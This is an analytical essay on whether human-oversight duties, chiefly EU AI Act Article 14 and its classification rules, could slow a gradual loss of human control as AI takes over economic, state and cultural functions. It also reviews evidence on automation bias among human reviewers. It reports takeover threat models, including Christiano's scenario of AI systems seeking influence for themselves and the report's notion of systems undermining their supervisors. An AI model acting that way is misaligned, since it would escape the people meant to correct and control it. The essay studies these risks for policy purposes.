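# Human-oversight laws and the gradual loss of control to AI

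## Faulty decisions and gradual loss of control

A human-oversight mandate is a legal duty that a person monitor, review, approve or be able to stop an AI system. Lawmakers wrote these duties with faulty decisions in mind, such as a hiring tool that scores women below equally qualified men or a benefits system that denies a family money it is entitled to. Gradual loss of control is a different problem, in which human influence over the economy, the state and culture slowly declines as AI takes over their functions. This would happen without any sudden takeover, and possibly without a single decision that a reviewer would call wrong. Some researchers think the decline could become irreversible. Whether oversight duties written for faulty decisions would also slow this decline depends on what drives it and what a reviewer can do about it.

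### Faulty decisions and the forms of oversight

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper that endorsed non-binding ethics guidelines, briefly states the older worry about faulty decisions. Machines that learn and act without human intervention may rely on incomplete data, attackers may tamper with them, and their decisions may be biased or mistaken. Such faults usually have an identifiable victim and a moment when somebody could have caught them, so the natural remedy is for someone to review the case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already allowed people to object to solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly serious effects on them, and to ask for a human to intervene.

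The Commission wanted stricter supervision for applications that could do more harm. One that might suggest an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer. This is sensible if the danger lies in single decisions, but less obviously so when it comes from the combined effect of millions of them.

The same paper defines three forms of oversight whose names have since become standard. With a human in the loop, a person approves or intervenes in each decision, which the Commission said is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in; the Commission's definition also includes intervention during design. With humans in command, people decide whether and how to use a system, taking into account its wider economic and social effects. Only this last form covers the decision to delegate,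 since the other two apply after someone has made it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish "control" from "oversight", which legal vocabulary tends to blur. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's run to prevent failures. "Oversight" is governance, or review after the fact, that finds failures, repairs them, or gives somebody a reason to avoid the next one. A right of appeal is oversight in this sense and does not prevent failures by itself. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve a computation the system has already settled provides only a veneer of oversight. Someone who monitors a system while it runs must understand it and be able to act before the damage happens. Nobody can do that for a car's fuel injection, because it runs too fast.

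### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of gradual loss of control. The title refers to a loss of influence that people can no longer reverse. Economies and governments now serve ordinary people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that these institutions cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or government without it.

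Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay for it because she also does work that somebody needs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Firms need workers, the workers' wages become demand, and demand determines what firms produce, without anyone having to intend the result.

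States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. This dependence also means people can resist, since police officers can refuse orders and a population can revolt. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or other rents and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens. This evidence is limited because even a rentier state needs human soldiers and officials, so it shows the effect of removing only the dependence on taxpayers.

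Culture is the least clear-cut of the three cases. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. This roughly limited how harmful a custom could become. That limit may no longer hold once AI systems can produce, select and pass on cultural material among themselves.

On this account, AI changes the need for human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI may compete across almost the whole range of cognitive work, which would leave people nowhere to move to. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why employers would replace people with AI without any malice. Copying a trained system takes only computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also provide people with minimum wages, safe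 conditions and social contributions, but have no comparable obligations to software. And if students and firms believe that machines will soon take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which makes the takeover more likely.

People's deliberate ways of steering institutions weaken at the same time. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can run the plant with AI, and a boycott does little when the boycotters' share of total spending has shrunk. Elections may continue, but politicians may come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to tell them what the existing law is. A government with automated surveillance and policing also has less reason to fear protests.

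Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not correct one another, because influence between them runs in both directions and can serve any purpose. A state can regulate a market that has gone wrong, but an industry can also influence the state and the culture, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its economic power to win friendly policy and friendly attitudes. They also argue that fixing one system can move the weakness to another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. People then have an income, but the government no longer depends on them for revenue, while they depend on it for everything. This reverses the old bargain between taxation and representation, and the state has less reason to support people just when they need it more.

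The milder end of this process is relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence declines towards zero. The harsher end is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to secure necessities because AI-run activity prices them out of land, energy and raw materials. Owning shares in the machines may not be enough protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite an example from the essayist Beren Millidge, who notes that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost its position to entrepreneurs.

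The argument's most awkward feature for oversight laws is that every AI system in it may do exactly what its operator told it to do. A purchasing system finds the cheapest supplier, a staffing system fills each post at the lowest cost, and a ministry's drafting system produces clear and lawful text. A reviewer who checked any of these outputs against the system's instructions would be right to approve it. Humans lose control gradually, through the combined effect of such outputs and as institutions stop needing people.

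The hypothesis is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls the idea that individual losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems "highly speculative" and notes that there is no method yet for detecting it. Some steps in the argument have better support than others. Considerable historical evidence supports the claim that institutions respond to those they depend on. The claim that AI will remove this dependence is a forecast, and early employment data do not settle it. Two national-level studies covered in the report, one Danish and one American, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, although other research found falling employment among younger Americans in occupations exposed to AI. Those studies describe the systems of 2025 and earlier. The claim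 that the change would be irreversible is the hardest to check, since the only direct evidence would arrive too late to be useful.

### Earlier accounts of a slow catastrophe

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the idea before it had this name. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that the familiar picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers is probably wrong. In the first half of his account, the problem comes from measurement. Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure over a short time, and machine learning makes it far more powerful, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. Police forces can therefore become very good at reducing reported crime without necessarily preventing crime, and firms can become very good at raising profits in ways that include deceiving customers and capturing regulators.

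For a while people notice such gaps and patch them. Later the patching becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, and they hand that over as well. Christiano did not expect people to agree on a moment when things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, informed observers would honestly disagree about whether the situation was bad, and a state that slowed down would fall behind its neighbours. In the more violent second half of his account, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, and a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which nobody can recover.

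Christiano described what happens if engineers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could gradually lose control even if engineers succeed. This difference matters for oversight because a reviewer who compared an AI's results with what its operators really wanted could find mismatches in Christiano's scenario, at least early on, but perhaps not in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

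It remains an open question how long the slow phase would last. In the discussion under the post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, but he conceded that the slow phase might look brief from outside, with perhaps about a year between the point where things go seriously wrong and an open takeover. Carl Shulman, another researcher, then argued that a world only partly under human control would not last, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose everything else. If the slow phase is that short, a duty that takes several years to legislate and enforce would have to be in place well before anyone saw the need for it.

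Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gave a more general account of the slow route. Her decisive hypothesis is the conventional view that an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening society's resilience until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission is trivial but the accumulated total does harm.

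To show how this might happen, Kasirzadeh describes a world in 2040 in which AI-made propaganda has wrecked public debate, surveillance has made citizens guarded, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The scenario is a thought experiment and includes no probabilities. Most of its elements are ordinary harms that regulators already pursue, such as manipulation, intrusive surveillance and infringements of rights. On Kasirzadeh's account, a law that reduced those harms would directly reduce the larger risk. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can lose control of its institutions even while each of them performs well, so such a law might not reduce that risk.

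### What "loss of control" means to regulators and researchers

Official documents mostly use "loss of control" to mean something other than the gradual loss discussed here. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it refers to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A footnote distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems undermine the people supervising them, from passive loss of control, in which broad adoption weakens human control because society relies on AI for decisions and other important functions. Gradual loss of control is close to the passive kind, but the report's chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind.

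The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models also defines loss of control in terms of the model. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces it, the risk is that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A country could keep that ability for every model within its borders and still have no realistic way to do without them.

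Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to bring order to the competing definitions. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, and placed each by its severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt. Three degrees came out of this:

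- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction.

Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain, but part of their analysis comes close to it. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions that one malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. People can create that state themselves by deploying capable systems in critical settings, one after another. Gradual delegation can therefore lead to sudden failure, and a law that slowed delegation might be worth having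 even for someone who doubts the rest of the disempowerment argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also treats a gradual onset as most likely, with models exerting influence across social, economic and decision-making domains.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and criticizes most of these definitions for asking instead whether people control the AI. A society could command its AI systems and still fail to get what it wants. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause this. Control in the paper's sense also depends on which person or group is considered, and at what level. An office worker may fully control one file while nobody controls what the office as a whole is doing,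 and oversight laws usually impose duties at the level of the file.

### Four tests for an oversight mandate

A bank might use AI to score loan applications in a country whose law requires a clerk to review every refusal before it goes out. The clerk sees the score and the documents and has the authority to overturn the result. This review is reasonable protection against a faulty refusal. Four tests, called coverage, effect, endurance and total, show how much it could do about gradual loss of control.

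The test of coverage is whether the duty applies to the function that people are delegating. Here it applies to loan refusals, but not to approvals, the systems that set interest rates, or the model that advises the board on how much to lend to households and how much to data-centre developers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that last choice may matter more than any individual loan, because it helps decide whom the economy serves. But lawmakers tend to hear complaints, and while rejected applicants have a reason to complain, hardly anyone complains about how a bank divides its lending.

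Effect means whether the human changes outcomes. Suppose the clerk reviews 1,000 refusals in a month and reverses two. The system may be excellent, or the clerk may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Both are consistent with the low reversal rate. To distinguish them, the bank would have to add files with known errors and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk catches almost none, the review is nominal oversight, which exists on paper but almost never alters a result.

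Suppose instead that the clerk is good and catches most of the planted errors. The question of endurance is whether that will still be true in five years, when the model is better and the bank's rivals have delegated more. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the clerk gets less practice at finding them and has weaker grounds for trusting her own judgement over the score. A competitor across the border, which isn't subject to the oversight duty, answers applicants in seconds. The bank's managers can respond by cutting the time for each file from twenty minutes to two. This breaks no rule and requires no change to the statute, but the clerk can no longer review files in the same way.

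The total test is whether the duty limits aggregate delegation, meaning the share of a society's decisions and functions that AI in effect carries out. Suppose the clerk easily passes the other tests. The bank then brings in AI for fraud checks, debt collection, recruitment and the management of its reserves, and appoints an equally good reviewer for each. Every review is genuine, but the bank has still handed over most of its judgement, because a duty to check each decision doesn't limit how many decisions AI makes. The reviewers' wages may slow the process somewhat. Setting a limit would require a human in command, with the authority to keep a function with people even though AI performs it well. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, though mostly as a stopgap, and they would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that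 AI makes. The clerk's monthly return would show the bank's regulator how many refusals she had reversed, but not that fraction.

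## Which uses of AI trigger an oversight duty in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Classification depends on a system's purpose, not on how autonomously it acts or how much of its work a firm has already handed over to AI. Checking a list is therefore largely enough to determine whether the requirement covers a given function.

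### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, if EU law requires a third party to assess the product before sale, as it does for some medical devices and toys. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and is more important for the decisions about people that firms and public authorities delegate to software.

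Annex III (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. To count as high-risk under Annex III, a system must match one of the 25 specific uses listed within these areas. For example, the list includes pricing health insurance for individuals but not pricing motor insurance. Most of the listed uses involve a judgement about a particular person, such as whether to admit a student, dismiss an employee, pay a benefit or grant asylum.

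Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system matches an entry depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

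Under the guidelines, a provider also cannot take a CV-ranking tool out of the high-risk class by requiring a recruiter to confirm the ranking, because the recruiter's involvement does not change what the tool is for. By the same logic, if a firm removes every person from a function that is not on the high-risk list, that does not make the function high-risk.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, so details could still change.

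### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system can match an entry in Annex III and still escape the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The European Commission limits this to four situations, in all of which a person still decides the substance of the case:

- A narrow procedural task changes the form or order of information without judging it. Software may sort school applications by the grade applied for, but a system that labels documents as more or less useful to an official is already making a judgement.
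- An improvement to finished human work leaves the outcome as it was. Polishing the style of a judge's draft qualifies, whereas proposing a substantially different solution does not.
- Pattern detection compares completed human decisions with earlier ones, for example to find anomalies in a teacher's grading. The result may prompt a second look, but a person must properly review the case before anything changes.
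- A preparatory task comes before the assessment and supplies general information. A system may point a benefits officer to the relevant legal provisions, but it may not recommend an outcome.

These exemptions do not cover any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, health, performance at work or similar traits. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that the Commission appears to allow no general exemption for other low-risk systems.

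Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty. Parliament and the member states kept the duty but simplified it, according to the law firm Cooley.

These exemptions make sense if the worry is faulty decisions, since a mistake by a filing tool rarely decides a case, but they are less reassuring if the worry is gradual loss of control. For example, the European Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must still review the relevant information in the reports. But an official who has found the summaries reliable for a year may stop opening the reports. The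 exemption would then be based on a review that no longer happens, and the provider, which classified the system before selling it, might never find out.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives examples of the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. These are all defects in a particular system, and gradual loss of control could happen without them.

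A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the measures must suit the system's risks, its context and its level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a listed use needs, although it has no bearing on whether a use is on the list. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

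- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
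- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires anyone to approve each decision. Article 14 mostly describes a human on the loop. The ability to set the system aside comes closest to a human in command, but it applies only to particular situations. A recruiter could ignore the ranking of one applicant, but Article 14 gives her no say over whether the company ranks applicants by machine. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how often overseers use their powers.

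The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing faces, gait or other biometric data with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 requires a person to confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it.

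However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The strongest form of review may therefore be missing where a false match has the most serious consequences, such as arrest or refusal of entry.

Article 14 applies to providers. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 26(2) does not specify how many cases one person may oversee or how long to spend on each.

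People who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity fall outside this scheme, because they are not deployers under the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu prints alongside Article 14. The European Commission also excludes tools that tailor a candidate's CV to a vacancy or rank vacancies for the candidate, because the candidate controls them and they operate outside the employer's selection process. If AI agents wrote most job applications and other agents ranked them, only the ranking would need a human overseer.

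### Seven functions of one firm

Suppose a firm with 300 employees sells heating equipment to households and building companies. It assigns seven functions to AI agents, and each agent has a single job. The table shows where Article 14 would apply under the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Function | Does Article 14 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Filtering and ranking job applicants is a listed use |
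| Credit checks | For households, yes; for companies, no | The entry covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons |
| Pricing | No | The only pricing on the list is for life and health insurance |
| Purchasing | Usually not | Comparing bids is not a listed use, but selecting a self-employed person is |
| Investment planning | No | No entry covers it |
| Lobbying drafts | No | The entry covers only elections and referendums |
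| Strategy | No | No entry covers it |

Hiring is the clearest case. The European Commission classes tools that rank applicants as high-risk even where recruiters are free to override them, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. Some smaller tasks, such as scheduling interviews or acknowledging applications, are exempt. An agent that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications, but not if it works out the qualifications itself, since these help determine who can get the job. An agent that assigns work to employees according to their punctuality or ratings is also high-risk, but one that assigns it by location or forklift permit is not.

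Whether an agent that checks credit is high-risk depends on whether it assesses people or only companies. A household that wants to pay for a boiler in instalments is applying for credit, which the Commission treats as an essential service. A building company that wants 60 days to pay is a legal person, so an agent that assesses only such companies is outside the high-risk class. This holds even when the owner personally backs a loan to the company and the agent examines the owner's finances, because the company is the main beneficiary. The Act also expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

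Pricing does not trigger the oversight duty, even if the agent uses the results of a credit check. The duty does apply if a single system assesses households' creditworthiness and sets their credit terms in one integrated process. An agent can also compare bids for a plumbing contract without triggering the duty, even if one bidder is a self-employed plumber. But if the agent in effect judges the plumber rather than the bid, the Commission would count this as selecting a person for work, which triggers the duty.

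An AI system used for lobbying triggers the oversight duty only if it is meant to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, and its output reaches people directly. A system that drafts a brief to a ministry about boiler standards meets neither condition. A system that drafts slogans for a political party to review and deliver is also excluded, because its output doesn't reach people directly. A firm would need an overseer if it launched a chatbot to persuade residents to vote against a gas heating ban in a local referendum.

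Investment planning and strategy are not listed as high-risk uses, but they can lead to a use that is. An agent that recommends closing a depot probably does not trigger Article 14, because it makes no decision about any particular worker. An agent that then chooses which 40 people to dismiss does trigger it, because the employment entry covers terminations, including redundancies. A person overseeing the second agent could correct an unfair choice among the workers, but the firm would already have decided to close the depot.

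Article 14 would therefore apply fully to one of the seven functions and partly to another, with a possible exception in purchasing. The other functions determine what the firm produces, whom it buys from and what it asks of government. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an economy gradually stops serving people partly through choices like these. The firm's managers may still choose to supervise all seven agents, and other laws may apply to some of them, but the AI Act's oversight duty would not require managers to keep people involved in most of the functions.

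### Agents with no fixed purpose

Many firms will prefer one general agent that can do any of these jobs, but such an agent is hard to classify under a law that relies on intended purpose. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the agent shortlisting candidates.

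If the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, the agent stays outside the high-risk class. If a firm then uses the agent to rank applicants, it changes the agent's intended purpose, and under Article 25 it can take on the provider's duties. The heating company would then have to make sure, among other things, that people could interpret the agent's output and stop the agent safely. It might not notice its new duties, because giving a general agent a new job can take only a typed sentence.

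A provider cannot avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk system into several agents that each look harmless. Suppose one agent collects CVs, a second summarises them and a third scores the candidates. Under its draft, the European Commission would assess the three as a single system if their joint output materially influenced a hiring decision, and the first two would lose any exemption they might have had alone. Freshfields, another law firm, reads the draft the same way.

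The rule combines components only if they contribute to an individual decision within a listed use. The heating firm's pricing, purchasing, investment and strategy agents might together run most of the company and constantly exchange information. They would still not form a high-risk system, because they don't jointly decide anyone's job application or loan.

The duty is less clear when a general agent is high-risk because of one use and a firm also uses it for others. For credit scores with several purposes, the Commission would check compliance only for the high-risk purpose. If it took the same approach to agents, the heating firm would be legally required to have someone oversee the agent while it ranked applicants, but not while it drafted the five-year plan. The stop button would be there in both cases because it is part of the product.

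### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. Articles 6, 14 and 26 will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

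The European Union gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, as were other guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Lawmakers thought keeping the original date would raise costs by more than they could justify. The Commission had contributed to the problem, since Article 6 required it to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 and it released only a draft in May. According to Cooley, industry and member states had complained that firms did not know how to demonstrate compliance. None of these reasons implies that human oversight is unnecessary, and the wording of Article 14 did not change.

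The European Union also narrowed the scope of the mandate by changing the definition of a safety component. Systems meant solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate a process do not count as having a safety function. Cooley explains that such systems avoid the high-risk duties if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. An AI system that only made a power network cheaper to run, and that could fail safely, would probably not be high-risk, even if its operators had forgotten how to run the network without it. The Omnibus also softened firms' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Firms must now take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

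The delay will have effects after December 2027 because of a grace period. A provider that has lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling units of it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The grace period gives private firms a reason to bring in systems early. The advantage may be short-lived for AI products that change every few months, depending on which updates regulators consider significant.

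Article 14 will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. That delay is tolerable for a known problem such as biased hiring, which existing discrimination law also addresses. It would be more serious if the slow phase of a loss of control is as short as Shulman expects.

### The case for a list of uses, and whether it could grow

One good reason to tie oversight to particular uses is proportionality. The European Commission explains that a limited list keeps the rules targeted and spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden. Competent overseers are scarce, and requiring one for every spam filter would take them away from asylum cases and job applications. A list also gives legal certainty, because a provider can check it before selling a product and get the same answer in every member state.

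A duty triggered by the total amount of work delegated to AI would have to fall on the firms that use AI rather than the firms that make it. The maker of a pricing tool does not know how many other functions its customers have automated, and a customer's total changes with each new system. Regulators would need data from many firms to know the total for an industry or a country. They would also have to decide how to weigh a thousand automated invoices against one automated investment plan. These difficulties explain why lawmakers chose a list of uses, but they do not make the unlisted uses less important.

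The list in Annex III can grow without a new law. According to the European Commission, the Act provides for a yearly review of the list and allows the Commission to add uses by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that Parliament and the member states have given it. Under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

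Some of the missing functions might meet the first condition. Systems that draft legislation or lobbying submissions could arguably fall under democratic processes, and the Act's general aims include protecting democracy and the rule of law. Systems that plan a firm's total headcount could arguably fall under employment. Investment planning and corporate strategy do not fit any of the eight areas, so Parliament and the member states would have to add a new area by ordinary legislation.

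The second condition is harder to meet. In gradual loss of control, the harm comes from many uses added together, and a single lobbying draft does not harm anyone's rights the way a wrongful refusal of asylum does. However, Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how widely people use a system and how much those affected depend on the outcome. The Commission could therefore argue that a harmless practice becomes a threat to democratic rights once most ministries and lobbyists rely on it. It would need evidence of how much they delegate to AI, but the EU database records only which systems exist and what they are for, not what share of a ministry's or firm's decisions they make.

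Even a successful amendment would only extend Article 14 to more systems. It would not cap how much of the economy or government AI may run. The EU treaties allow the Commission to change only the non-essential elements of a law by delegated act, and such a cap would be hard to describe as non-essential. The Act deals with loss of control separately, through its rules for general-purpose models, which require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

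## What a human reviewer changes in a single decision

A bank clerk who reviews a loan refusal can improve the outcome only if she has information that the model lacked or misread, notices the mismatch, trusts her own judgment over the model's score, and is right. Researchers have studied these steps mostly in medicine, hiring and criminal justice. Reviewers can lose influence at each step, though the size of the loss varies widely across studies. Part of the loss occurs because reviewers sensibly defer to a good model.

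### What lawmakers expected of reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green objects that almost any human involvement means a decision is no longer "solely" automated, so an agency can escape the restriction by having somebody rubber-stamp the output. Judges and caseworkers mostly had discretion already. None of the documents defined "meaningful" precisely, but they implied that the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

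Green concluded that the vast majority of the research shows people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions expected of them. The survey is now partly out of date because it predates the final AI Act and its evidence comes from narrow tools such as risk scores and facial recognition.

Critics of such laws sometimes call the reviewer a "warm body", someone whose presence satisfies the rule and changes nothing else. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto apply the phrase to EU law in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025). They think the AI Act's drafters presumed that overseers had almost superhuman abilities and could do everything Article 14 lists. They also criticise lawmakers for trusting people mainly because human flaws are familiar. That trust can protect bad practices because they are human, and it can lead lawmakers to overlook automation that works better.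 Schwemer and Koivisto want evidence about when human input helps, and suggest error rates as one possible benchmark.

Even a flawless reviewer can change only what her role allows. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the possible roles with a tool from the theory of computation, in which a program can pause and consult an outside source. Here the outside source is a person. They illustrate the roles with software that plans a car journey:

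- In trivial monitoring, the software proposes one route and the driver takes it or leaves it. She can stop the process but has no influence on the calculation.
- In endpoint action, the software offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most economical, and the driver picks one. Her answer becomes the final output.
- In involved interaction, the driver says that she wants to visit her sibling, and the software asks when, why and with whom. Her answers change what it works out next, and it may end up suggesting the train.

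A clerk who can only delay a model's refusal is doing trivial monitoring, while one who can replace it with an approval is taking endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues expect involved interaction to be the safest because people can catch problems before the end, though it also makes the process harder to predict and explain. The clerk reviews the case after the model has finished, so she can contribute only through a single decision.

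### From the output to the signature

Seeing the score first affects what the clerk looks for in the file. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, often without realising it. This can happen even when the score is accurate. A clerk who sees a probability of default will tend to look for evidence about default, and may give less thought to whether the applicant's circumstances have changed.

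People are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view, which is called anchoring. A simulated test on mammograms shows how large the combined effect of a suggestion can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated about 20% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 80% when it was right. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The advice was invented, so the results do not show how often a working tool misleads radiologists.

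Wang and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect with a real system. They asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI help. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites this result as a case of oversight failing in just the way Article 14 anticipates.

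The clinicians made 8,000 diagnoses with AI and got only 290 wrong. In 132 of those 290 cases, they had been right without the AI and then adopted its wrong diagnosis. In 833 other cases, they had been wrong alone and were right with the AI. Their overall accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The AI may not have caused all 132 mistakes, because people who read the same scan twice sometimes reach different diagnoses. In roughly 60 cases, clinicians moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI's suggestion was wrong.

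The clinicians' average reading time also fell, from 14 seconds a scan to 9.4. Doctors without specialist training in sports medicine cut theirs from 16.1 seconds to 8.9, while the experts' times hardly changed. Saving time is one reason to use such a tool, but a reviewer who spends half as long on a scan has less chance of seeing what the tool missed. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI that preselects job applicants, confirms that the quality of people's decisions depends on how thoroughly they check the recommendations.

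Reviewers can also resist the AI and still be influenced by it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In early 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed addition and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

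Some of the professionals worked alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told those with AI advice which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both AIs equally. Those working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

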